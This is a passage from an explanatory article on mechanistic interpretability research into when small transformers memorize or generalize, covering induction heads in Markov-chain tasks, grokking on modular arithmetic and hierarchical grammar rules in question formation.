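The circuit that generalizes from pairs is a statistical induction head, but its wiring differs from the textbook version. Although an induction head doesn't need a feedforward layer, the information for the queries, keys and values in this network passes mainly through the first feedforward layer. Two networks could therefore both have an induction head and still differ when compared edge by edge.

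The tracing worked less well for memorizing networks trained on more chains. The pair-based memorizing circuit in the table comes from a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the same circuit performed poorly on its own, and adding edges improved it only slightly. The patching experiment also worked on these networks, so they still seem to use the same general procedure, but more connections between their parts matter.

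### The task recognition head

Gibson and colleagues call the pair-based memorizing circuit a *task recognition head*. Researchers had already found task vectors in large language models, but according to Gibson and colleagues, nobody had found a circuit that produces and uses them. In this circuit, the calculation is

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state) over the sequence,

prediction = ψ(current state, φ).

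The first attention head and first feedforward layer together compute the encoder, λ. The second attention head takes the average, which is the task vector, φ. The second feedforward layer is the decoder, ψ.

In the two-state example, one number per pair is enough. Let λ be 1 for a switch (AB or BA) and 0 for a repeat (AA or BB). The sequence A B A B A B A A has six switches among seven pairs, so φ = 6/7 ≈ 0.86. From φ and the sequence length, the decoder can compute the first stored chain's weight, which is 87%. Since the current state is A, it predicts B with probability 0.85.

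The encoder has to be nonlinear. An encoder that added one number for the previous state to another for the current state would give the same average for A B A B as for A A B B. In both sequences, the first state in a pair is A twice and B once, and the second is A once and B twice. The switch code distinguishes the sequences, giving averages of 1 and 1/3. An attention head can only average its inputs after a linear transformation, so the circuit needs the first feedforward layer to encode the pairs.

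In the patching experiment, inserting a task vector from one chain while the network processed a sequence from another made it predict with the first chain's probabilities. The network still applied those probabilities to the current state of the sequence it was processing, which supports the separate roles of φ and the current state in the formula. A similar experiment, which patched the output of the first attention head instead, worked on the networks that memorize with single symbols. Both kinds of memorization therefore seem to rely on a task vector.

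The vector could represent which stored chain is likely, or it could be a compressed record of the pair counts. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover either the chain's identity or the pair statistics from the transformer's vectors, and compared the results with those from vectors trained to carry one or the other. When the number of chains wasn't too large for the size of the vector, the decoders recovered the chain's identity better from the transformer's vectors than from vectors trained to carry pair statistics. They never recovered pair statistics better from the transformer's vectors than from vectors trained to carry the chain's identity. This suggests that the task vectors in memorizing networks mainly represent the probabilities of the stored chains.

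### Why the induction head forms suddenly

With many training chains, the network switches abruptly from using single-symbol counts to using an induction head. To explain this, Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer to eight adjustable numbers, plus preferences for particular distances in the sequence. Two quantities drive the change: δ, which sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β, which sets how strongly the second layer matches the current state with its earlier occurrences. They play the same roles as *a* and *b* in Reddy's formula for the image task.

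When δ and β are both zero, each layer averages over the whole sequence, which gives the single-symbol solution. A rough calculation suggests that the loss is flat at this point and that raising either quantity alone gains nothing. The network might then have to wait for a lucky fluctuation. A more careful calculation finds a small slope in both directions. For sequences of length *N*, the two quantities initially grow at the rates

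dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N),

where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, which is roughly log *N*, and *I* and *F* are positive numbers that depend on the chains.

*F* comes from a slight tendency of random chains to return to the state they were in two steps earlier. If the state after two steps were independent of the starting state, the probabilities of returning to each of the ten states would sum to 1. For random chains the sum averages about 1.08, so *F* is about 0.08. Attending to the previous state therefore helps a little even before the second layer can use the information properly. A similar correlation drives β. Where some state often follows the current one, the current state is slightly overrepresented among the symbols seen so far.

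These small effects push δ and β in the right direction. When both reach about 1, the loss falls steeply, which explains the sudden drop. To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last symbol of every sequence at random, which removes the two-step tendency. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of the training time instead of in proportion to it.

The theory also predicts that, for training on sequences of a fixed length, the time until the drop grows in proportion to *N*/log *N*. This held in the simplified network and in a fuller transformer trained with plain gradient descent. It failed with rotary position encoding, the main network's method of representing positions, so the theory explains why the change is sudden but doesn't predict its timing in the main experiments. On another task, Muşat and colleagues found that the time grew with the square of the input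 length, so no single rule covers all induction heads.

### The first threshold: a race between circuits

After the single-symbol stage, a main network trained on few chains learns to memorize them, first with single symbols and then gradually with pairs. If it trains on many chains, it forms an induction head instead. To locate the boundary, Gibson and colleagues checked whether the second layer's induction-head attention rose above a set level at any time in the first 10,000 training steps. They found a threshold of about 94 chains, which fits well with the change that Park and colleagues saw just above 64. Hardly any networks ended up in between, and close to the threshold the random seed can determine which way a network develops.

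The explanation lies in how quickly each algorithm develops. Memorization takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form for any number of chains above the threshold. Memorization therefore develops faster below 94 chains, and the induction head develops faster above 94.

A gate like the one in Bryan Chan and colleagues' account of the image task explains why the leading circuit can keep the other from developing. Training shifts the gate towards whichever circuit currently gives the correct next state a higher probability. The gate also scales the gradients, so each circuit's learning signal is multiplied by its share of the prediction. Suppose the gate starts at 0.5 and the memorizing circuit is slightly ahead. By the time the gate gives memorization 90% of the weight, the factor for the induction head has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. If the gate moves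 faster than the circuits develop, a small early lead can determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have made better predictions.

Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each circuit separately.

The first intervention slowed the formation of the induction head by making the gradient for attention to the previous state ten times smaller. It did not change the network's predictions at any given weights, and it allowed ten times as many training steps. The threshold roughly doubled, which would put it near 190 chains. A network trained on 150 chains, for example, would now memorize without forming an induction head first.

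In the second, they sped up memorization by giving the second feedforward layer a learned label for the chain that generated each sequence, so the network no longer had to work out which chain it was reading. The threshold rose about tenfold.

Both changes moved the threshold in the direction the race explanation predicts. Further tests showed that each change affected the speed of its target circuit and had little effect on the other circuit. The first change gives cleaner evidence for the race, because the chain label makes memorization easier and potentially more accurate as well as faster, so speed may not account for the whole tenfold shift.

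Another possible influence on the first threshold is that the right chain becomes harder to identify from single-symbol counts as the number of chains grows. At some point, the ideal single-symbol memorizing predictor becomes worse than the ideal induction head, which would favour the induction head even without a race. But slowing the gradient doesn't change either ideal predictor's loss, so this effect can't explain why the threshold doubled.

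### Generalization that doesn't last

Above 94 chains, the induction head forms first, but the network may still memorize later. The pair-based memorizing predictor has a lower training loss than the induction head because it uses information about which chains are possible. With an intermediate number of chains, the network first forms an induction head and does well on new chains. It then slowly develops a task recognition head and does worse on them. Gibson and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the list of chains.

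The more chains there are, the longer the generalizing period lasts. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the ideal pair-based generalizing predictor, which a network can't achieve without memorizing. For *K* chains, the time grew roughly as

1/(7,000 − K)².

Halving the distance to 7,000 chains, for example by going from 3,500 to 5,250, therefore makes the period about four times as long. The period goes to infinity as the number of chains approaches 7,000, so above this second threshold the induction head should remain permanently.

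This second threshold of 7,000 is an extrapolation, the point at which a curve fitted to the measured times becomes infinite. The network's loss keeps falling slowly during training, and no finite run can show that it would *never* memorize.

A second method put the threshold at about 5,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues compared the network's loss on each training chain with that of the ideal generalizing predictor, and counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss was lower by more than a set margin. They chose the margin using networks trained on unlimited chains, which can't have memorized any. Above about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them, and the proportion fell steadily as the number of chains grew. Extending this trend to zero gives the estimate of 5,000. But the memorized proportions are themselves projections of where each run would have ended, so this estimate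 also depends on extrapolation. The two methods agree only on the threshold's order of magnitude.

### The second threshold: a limit on storage and decoding

Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to the network's capacity. A list of 7,000 chains contains 630,000 free probabilities, while the main network has about 91,000 weights, calculated from its dimensions. Some limit is therefore plausible, but we can't work out where it lies from these counts, because the network could memorize the chains approximately.

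To find the bottleneck, they built a smaller model that contains only a task recognition head. It receives the pairs directly, encodes them, averages the results and decodes the average together with the current state. Because this model has no induction head, the experimenters could measure how many chains it can handle before memorization no longer beats the ideal generalizing predictor on the training chains. They changed one part at a time:

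| Change to the small model | Effect on the number of chains |
|---|---|
| One more hidden layer in the encoder | Almost none |
| One fewer hidden layer in the decoder | About ten times fewer |
| Longer task vector, up to about 100 numbers | Roughly exponential growth |

Encoding the pairs is therefore easier than turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities for thousands of chains. This is consistent with a limit on what the network can store and decode, but the evidence comes from the small model. That model's standard version has two hidden layers in the decoder, while the main transformer has one, so its limits don't carry over directly. Gibson and colleagues tested the race behind the first threshold by intervening on the transformer itself, but they present capacity only as the likely cause of the second.

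A generalizing solution starts to appear at the first threshold and stops being temporary at the second. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in linear regression is closer to the second, because they defined it by whether further training moves the network towards memorization or away from it. An experimenter who trains each network for a fixed time and tests it on new chains could find an apparent threshold anywhere between the two. Researchers disagree about whether speed or capacity sets the switching point in general, but in this system each appears to set a different threshold.

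### When the task recognition head generalizes

The task recognition head can also generalize. When Gibson and colleagues trained the small model, which has no induction head, on more and more chains, its loss on both training chains and new ones approached that of the ideal pair-based generalizing predictor. To generalize, the model needed a task vector of about 100 numbers, enough for a full ten-state transition matrix, and a decoder powerful enough to read the probabilities from it. The training data also had to contain enough different chains. With few chains, the model memorized even when its task vector was long enough.

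In the two-state example, the same circuit can memorize or generalize, with identical encoding and averaging steps and only a different decoder. If the symbols switch in 20% of the pairs, then φ = 0.2. A memorizing decoder compares this value with its stored chains and predicts a switch with probability 0.5. A generalizing decoder uses the value directly and predicts a switch with probability 0.2.

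A full transformer can do this too. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average uniformly, which prevents an induction head from forming. Once the residual stream had about 100 numbers per position, the network again matched each of the four predictors, including the one that generalizes from pairs, under different conditions. The main network has only 64 numbers per position, which may help explain why it generalizes with an induction head instead.

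If a network's training data are unknown, finding a circuit that encodes pairs, averages them and decodes the result would therefore not show whether the network memorizes. To find out, one would have to test it on chains outside its training data or examine what its task vector represents.

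## Modular arithmetic: how much of the table must be shown

The Markov chain experiments varied the number of tasks. With modular arithmetic, researchers can keep a single task and vary how much of it they show. Addition modulo 5 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. The whole task fits in a table, in which question marks stand for the cells that the network doesn't see in training:

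| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't encode that 3 comes after 2. Because there is only one task, memorizing here means storing individual cells of the table instead of whole tasks, and a network that has only stored cells can't predict the ones it wasn't shown. The input contains no solved examples, so neither memorizing nor generalizing involves in-context learning.

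### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy, measured on the remaining cells, was barely better than chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. Grokking is this rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is nearly perfect.

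The delay depends strongly on how much of the table is used for training. Power and colleagues measured it on the 120-by-120 table for composing permutations of five objects. When they trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed increased the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes this time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training cells hardly changed. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together, so grokking is typical of datasets only a little larger than the minimum for generalization.

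The minimum share of the table a network must see to generalize depends on the operation. Networks tended to need less data for operations in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter than for similar ones in which it does. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize in the time allowed even with 95% of the table.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, or about 3,800 of its 12,769 cells. The network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Modulo 5, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, and 3 + 4 works as follows:

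1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°.
2. The attention and feedforward layers combine them using cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B. The results are −0.81 and 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144°.
3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* a score, or *logit*, equal to the cosine of the difference between 144° and the angle of *c*. The score is highest for 2, which is at 144°.

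The network does this on several circles at once. On a circle with *frequency* 2, neighbouring numbers are 144° apart instead of 72°. The scores for 3 + 4 are then:

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Adding the circles makes the correct answer stand out more. This matters even more with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies, and networks with other seeds used the same method with different frequencies.

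Ablation supports this account. Removing the five frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else cut the test loss by 70%. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, seems to learn something similar. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in one that learned modular addition from images, and the model's internal features also combined according to these trigonometric identities.

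### Three phases of training

Knowing the frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to measure how far the network depended on them at each point in training. They divided the run into three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training cells:

1. **Memorization, up to 1,400 epochs.** The training loss falls, and it falls just as well when the experimenters remove the five frequencies from the output. The network is not yet using them.
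2. **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400 epochs.** Removing the frequencies does more and more damage to the training loss. The network is therefore coming to rely on the circles even for cells it has already memorized, although the test loss stays high.
3. **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000 epochs.** The sum of the squared weights drops sharply as the network loses its memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly falls.

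The generalizing circuit therefore develops gradually, and much of it forms before test accuracy jumps. Until the cleanup, the memorizing part of the network probably adds misleading scores on cells left out of training.

The falling weights suggest that weight decay drives the change. In these experiments, networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularization. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout favour spreading a computation over many neurons, as the trigonometric method does.

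### Why more data favours the generalizing circuit

Once the network fits every training cell, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident, which requires larger logits and usually larger weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out that weight decay opposes this growth by penalizing the sum of the squared weights. They call a circuit more *efficient* if it produces logits of a given size with smaller weights. If both circuits fit the training cells, the network can keep the same confidence at a lower penalty by shifting weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

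A memorizing circuit has to store every cell, so as the number of cells shown grows, it needs larger weights to stay equally confident about all of them. A generalizing circuit doesn't need to change, because it already gives the right answer for the new cells.

In an invented example, the generalizing circuit needs 100 units of squared weight to reach a certain level of confidence, however many cells there are, while the memorizing circuit needs 0.05 units per cell. The memorizing circuit therefore needs less squared weight than the generalizing circuit with 1,000 cells (50 units) and more with 4,000 (200 units). The two need the same amount at 2,000 cells, which would be the *critical dataset size*.

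The delay in grokking requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn, so that memorization solves the training data first. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation that learned how much weight to give two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all cells and one correct only on the training cells. Test performance improved late when the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn. It improved without a delay when both tables were equally fast to learn, and never improved when the generalizing table was less efficient.

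The idea was tested on one-layer transformers and the addition table modulo 113, by measuring separately how large the weights must be to memorize and to generalize. Networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized, gave the first measurement. Networks trained on large parts of the real table gave the second, after a check that nearly all of their output had the trigonometric form. For the same logits, the memorizing networks needed larger weights when they had more cells to store, but the generalizing networks did not. The measurements also varied considerably between seeds, so there may not be one critical training-set size that applies to every run.

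### Two effects near the critical size

Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects from the theory before observing them. One, which they call *ungrokking*, should occur when a network that has grokked continues training on fewer cells than the critical size. Memorizing then becomes the more efficient solution, so the network should lose its ability to generalize. To test this, they trained networks on the full table and then on small parts of it. When the part was small enough, accuracy on the removed cells fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

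This is strong evidence for the theory. The new data didn't contradict the old, and the network already got every remaining answer right. The drop was also sharp as a function of dataset size and occurred at the same size for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Weight decay affects both circuits equally, so it shouldn't change which one is more efficient. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and permutation tables, though the strength of weight decay did matter on some of them.

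In the other effect, *semi-grokking*, test accuracy rises late and only to a moderate level. This can happen near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. The researchers trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, from 1,500 to 2,050 cells. At least six of the 200 runs semi-grokked, and one of those reached 83% test accuracy.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory, which would also have allowed the network to settle entirely on one circuit. Semi-grokking may also be temporary. Many other runs stayed at moderate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing completely, and Varma and colleagues suspect many of the semi-grokked networks would have done the same with more training. They think training may find several generalizing circuits in turn, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last.

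### A critical size is not a fixed number of cells

The switch occurs at a different dataset size depending on whether the network has already grokked. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 cells to reach roughly 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already grokked needed only 800 to 1,000 to maintain it. A network can therefore keep a generalizing circuit when trained on a dataset from which it would be unlikely to learn one. Varma and colleagues for this reason call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

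Training length matters too. When Nanda and colleagues varied the proportion of the table they showed, they found:

| Share of the addition table modulo 113 | Number of cells | Result within 40,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | about 1,300–2,600 | No generalization |
| 30–50% | about 3,800–6,400 | Grokking |
| 60% or more | 7,700 or more | Immediate generalization |

Some runs in the semi-grokking experiment, which used nearly the same network and training method, generalized fully on 2,050 cells or fewer, but only after millions of epochs. Stopping at 40,000 epochs would have made the threshold look too high.

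How much of the table must be shown also depends on its size. For addition modulo 401, networks that saw 10% of the table never generalized, although this was about 16,000 cells, more than the entire table modulo 113. With 20%, they generalized immediately. The two tables have different thresholds, both in number of cells and as a percentage.

One result for a smaller table seems to conflict with the prediction that the strength of weight decay doesn't matter. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the table modulo 53, or about 840 cells, the networks generalized only with weight decay five times as strong. Stronger weight decay also speeds up grokking, so the networks with weaker weight decay may have needed more time.

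A more serious problem for the efficiency theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the run on division modulo 97. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that ordinary gradient descent also favours smaller weights, but more weakly.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) also connects grokking with the size of the weights, but does not compare circuits. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, training loss is typically L-shaped, staying low above a certain size, while test loss is U-shaped, low only in an intermediate range. A network with very large weights can therefore fit the training data long before its weights shrink enough for it to generalize. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. These results are good evidence that the size of the weights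 affects the delay, but ungrokking is harder to explain without comparing how large the weights must be for each solution to fit the remaining data.

### Many tables at once

In *Learning to grok* (2024), He, Doshi and colleagues trained networks on an incomplete table and also asked how many tasks a network needs. Each task is a rule z = ax + by modulo 29 with its own pair of coefficients *a* and *b*, which gives 841 possible tasks. The input contains up to 32 solved examples (x, y, z) but not the coefficients, so the network has to infer the rule.

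The researchers varied the number of training tasks and the share of the 841 input pairs (x, y) that they used in training. Six-layer transformers ended up in one of four regimes:

| Training tasks, new input pairs | New tasks, familiar input pairs | New tasks, new input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

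Showing the network more input pairs helped it with new pairs, as it does for a single table. Its ability to solve new tasks depended mainly on the number of training tasks. It began to solve them when trained on 256 tasks, about 30% of all possible tasks, and its performance on the training tasks got worse at the same point. This suggests that the network had switched from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one.

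With 256 training tasks, the six-layer network got better at new tasks and then worse, while the four-layer network kept much of its ability until the end of training. He et al. attribute the difference to the deeper network's greater capacity to memorize. With 512 tasks, networks of all three depths tested kept the ability until the end of training.

These results depended on how the researchers arranged the data. Every batch contained the same number of sequences from each task, and all the tasks in a batch shared the same inputs. When the researchers drew batches at random instead, the networks couldn't learn any of the tasks.

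Depth also affected how the networks solved new tasks. Suppose the hidden rule is z = 2x + 3y, this time modulo 5, and the input contains the example (1, 2) → 3.

- **Ratio matching** looks for an example that is a multiple of the new input. The input (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), so the answer is 2 × 3 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5.
- **Modular regression** combines several examples. The input (3, 4) isn't a multiple of (1, 2). But with a further example (1, 0) → 2, the network can write it as 2 × (1, 2) + (1, 0), and the answer is 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, which is 3.

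With one example, both two-layer and four-layer networks used ratio matching. With about ten, the four-layer network switched to modular regression and was nearly perfect on new tasks, but the two-layer network still relied on ratio matching. Modulo 29, ratio matching can use each example to solve only one in 30 of the non-zero inputs, so ten examples cover at most a third of them. Modular regression can solve every input from two examples, as long as neither is a multiple of the other. The number of tasks determined whether the networks generalized at all, but not which of these algorithms they used.

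### Clock and pizza

Transformers trained on the same addition table can learn different generalizing algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Their standard one-layer transformer added angles, as in the earlier work, and they call this algorithm the *clock*. Adding angles requires multiplying the cosines and sines of the two numbers, which attention can do because it multiplies what it reads from a position by an attention weight. When the researchers fixed the attention weights at a constant value, the network could no longer multiply in this way and learned a different algorithm, which they call the *pizza*.

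A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Modulo 5, the pairs that add up to 2 give these midpoints:

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72° | 1 | 144° |
| 0 and 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 144° |
| 3 and 4 | 252° | 0.81 | 504°, the same as 144° |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. To find the line, the network doubles the midpoint's angle, so that opposite directions give the same result. It can do this with absolute values, which a feedforward layer computes easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by checking the layer's output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines how the neurons produce the doubling.

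The logit for an answer *c* at frequency *k* is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p,

where *p* is the modulus. The clock's logit is the same without the first factor. This factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so a pizza network is least confident about numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Several circles make up for this. On a circle with frequency 2, the midpoint of 0 and 2 is 0.81 from the centre instead of 0.31.

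The factor also distinguishes the algorithms when both networks have perfect accuracy. For each circle of the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Reducing this network to a single circle lowered its accuracy to 33%, and its mistakes depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts.

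Zhong and colleagues then mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza, while those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the clock. In wider networks, the switch from pizza to clock came at a higher proportion of learned attention, perhaps because width gives the feedforward layer more power but adds little to attention. Near the boundary, some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

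These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had number embeddings circular enough to include, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind them for later work. Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric method in every network that had generalized with weight decay, but they tested how well cosines explained the output, not how closely the embeddings followed a circle, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

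### One algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the exact theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

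The circles supply something like these remainders. Modulo 113, a circle with frequency 14 returns to almost the same place every eight numbers, so it gives roughly the remainder after division by 8 but can't separate an answer from one that is 8 higher. A circle with frequency 35 repeats roughly every 3.2 numbers, so it does separate the two. With enough circles, only one answer scores highly on all of them, whether a network adds the angles on each circle or finds them from midpoints.

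Whether the two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The abstract description explains why both need several frequencies, but predicting which sums a network with only one circle will get wrong still requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

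## Question formation: which grammar rule a mixed set of sentences teaches

On modular addition, the clock and the pizza are different algorithms, but both give the right answer to every sum. In English grammar, two rules can agree on every training example and still give different answers on other sentences. To turn "The dog will run" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "will" to the front: "Will the dog run?" The *linear rule* produces this by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. The *hierarchical rule* produces it by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. "The dog that can bark will run" has two auxiliaries, and the rules disagree:

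- Linear rule: "Can the dog that bark will run?"
- Hierarchical rule: "Will the dog that can bark run?"

Only the second is correct English. But both rules apply to sentences the network has never seen, so learning either one is different from memorizing the training examples. The data therefore determine both whether the network learns a general rule and which of the two it learns.

The experiments use artificial datasets of simple English sentences. Every question in the training data fits both rules. For example, both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A separate test uses 10,000 sentences for which the rules give different questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on this test, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. Random guessing gives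 about 25%.

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same experimental design to German questions and other grammatical changes, and treats the result as a measure of the architecture's built-in preference. If the training sentences can also change the result, the test measures the combined effect of the architecture and the data.

### A rule that appears late

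Several studies had concluded that transformers prefer the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that those studies had stopped training too early. They trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten seeds at each depth. Accuracy on ordinary questions levelled off early, and previous researchers had taken this as the signal to stop. At that point, average accuracy on the unambiguous sentences was below 40% even at the best depth. By the end of training it had reached at least 80%.

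Murty and colleagues call this late improvement *structural grokking*. Here the network moves from one general rule to another, whereas in grokking on modular arithmetic it moves from memorized answers to a general rule.

Accuracy also depended on the network's depth. At intermediate depths, it eventually crossed 80% with most seeds, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. The earlier studies had used either one to three layers or twelve, so depth may explain some of their results too.

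Murty and colleagues measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each network's processing of a sentence. The approximation was best at the depth that generalized best. The size of the weights, which is closely connected with grokking on modular arithmetic, grew at every depth and did not distinguish the successful depths from the others. Even for networks that failed the test, the trees that best approximated their processing resembled the correct grammatical structure. Finding such trees in a network therefore doesn't show that it uses the hierarchical rule to form questions.

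### Copying statements changes how networks form questions

Murty and colleagues varied the network and the training time, while Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the training sentences. Qin and colleagues trained six-layer transformers for 300,000 steps, with 50 seeds per dataset.

Besides questions, the standard training data contain a second task, in which the network reads a statement and copies it unchanged. A marker after the statement indicates whether to copy it or turn it into a question. Copied statements can have any structure, because they don't show which auxiliary to move. Two kinds matter:

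- In a *right-branching* statement, the relative clause comes after the main verb: "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait."
- In a *centre-embedded* statement, the relative clause comes between the subject and its verb: "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

Qin and colleagues kept all the training questions and changed only the statements. When the data contained no centre-embedded statements, the network did not learn the hierarchical rule with any of the 50 seeds, whether it copied right-branching statements or none at all. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Every network scored 100% on ordinary questions, so the usual test would have shown no difference.

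Copying a statement affects how a network forms questions because training covers the whole sequence, so the network also has to predict each word of the statement the first time it appears. In an invented example, "The dogs that chase the cat do run", it has to predict "do" instead of "does", although the nearest noun is "cat". Matching the auxiliary to "dogs" requires tracking which subject belongs to which verb, and the hierarchical rule requires the same information. In a right-branching statement, the auxiliary directly follows its subject, so the network can predict its form from the preceding word. Qin and colleagues cite earlier research in which transformers learned the hierarchical rule only when trained to predict the whole sequence, which fits this explanation. Their own evidence comes from the networks' answers, not from tracing a circuit.

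A second task, which does not rely on copied statements, also supports the claim that centre embedding matters. In *tense inflection*, the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should become "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles". A network that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun instead of the subject writes "smile". A training sentence of either kind fits both rules if its two nouns are both singular or both plural.

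Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% while keeping the total number fixed. At 5%, most seeds did worse than chance on unambiguous right-branching sentences and about as well as chance on centre-embedded ones. By 50%, most seeds succeeded on both. The centre-embedded sentences therefore also changed how the networks handled right-branching ones.

The type of centre embedding made less difference. The main subject can also be the subject of the relative clause, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", or its object, as in "The keys that the bear uses are on the table". Both types were equally effective at teaching the hierarchical rule for questions. For tense inflection, the first type had a stronger effect, but networks trained mostly on the second still preferred the hierarchical rule.

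These results bear on an old debate in linguistics about whether the sentences children hear are enough to teach them grammar. Qin and colleagues' networks were never trained on a question that distinguished the two rules, but many learned the correct rule from statements. This supports the view that simple questions can be enough if a learner also encounters richer sentences elsewhere. It doesn't show that children learn this way, and the result also depends on what the learner starts with, which is what the debate is about.

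### Small changes in the mixture

Qin and colleagues built five datasets to test what happens when the data contain both kinds of statement. Each dataset had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements. Changing only 1 per cent of the statements, or 500 sentences, could change the outcome.

| Right-branching share of the statements | Result on unambiguous sentences |
|---|---|
| 0% | Networks usually learn the hierarchical rule |
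| 1% | Networks learn the hierarchical rule much less often |
| 10% | Some stable runs follow the hierarchical rule and others the linear rule |
| 99% | Networks consistently learn the linear rule |
| 100% | Accuracy is about 25%, so networks follow neither rule |

The last two rows are surprising because right-branching statements push a network towards the linear rule, but it learned that rule reliably only when the data also contained a few centre-embedded statements. A possible reason is that training data with only right-branching sentences has no relative clauses inside the subject. Every sentence in the unambiguous test has one, and the training data doesn't determine how the network should handle it.

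The original dataset also mixes the two kinds of statement. When Qin and colleagues trained on it, all the runs followed the linear rule when the training loss levelled off, and some began to follow the hierarchical rule only later. They conclude that structural grokking comes from competition between the two kinds of statement, and argue that without this competition a network learns one of the rules directly.

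### Runs that settle and runs that swing

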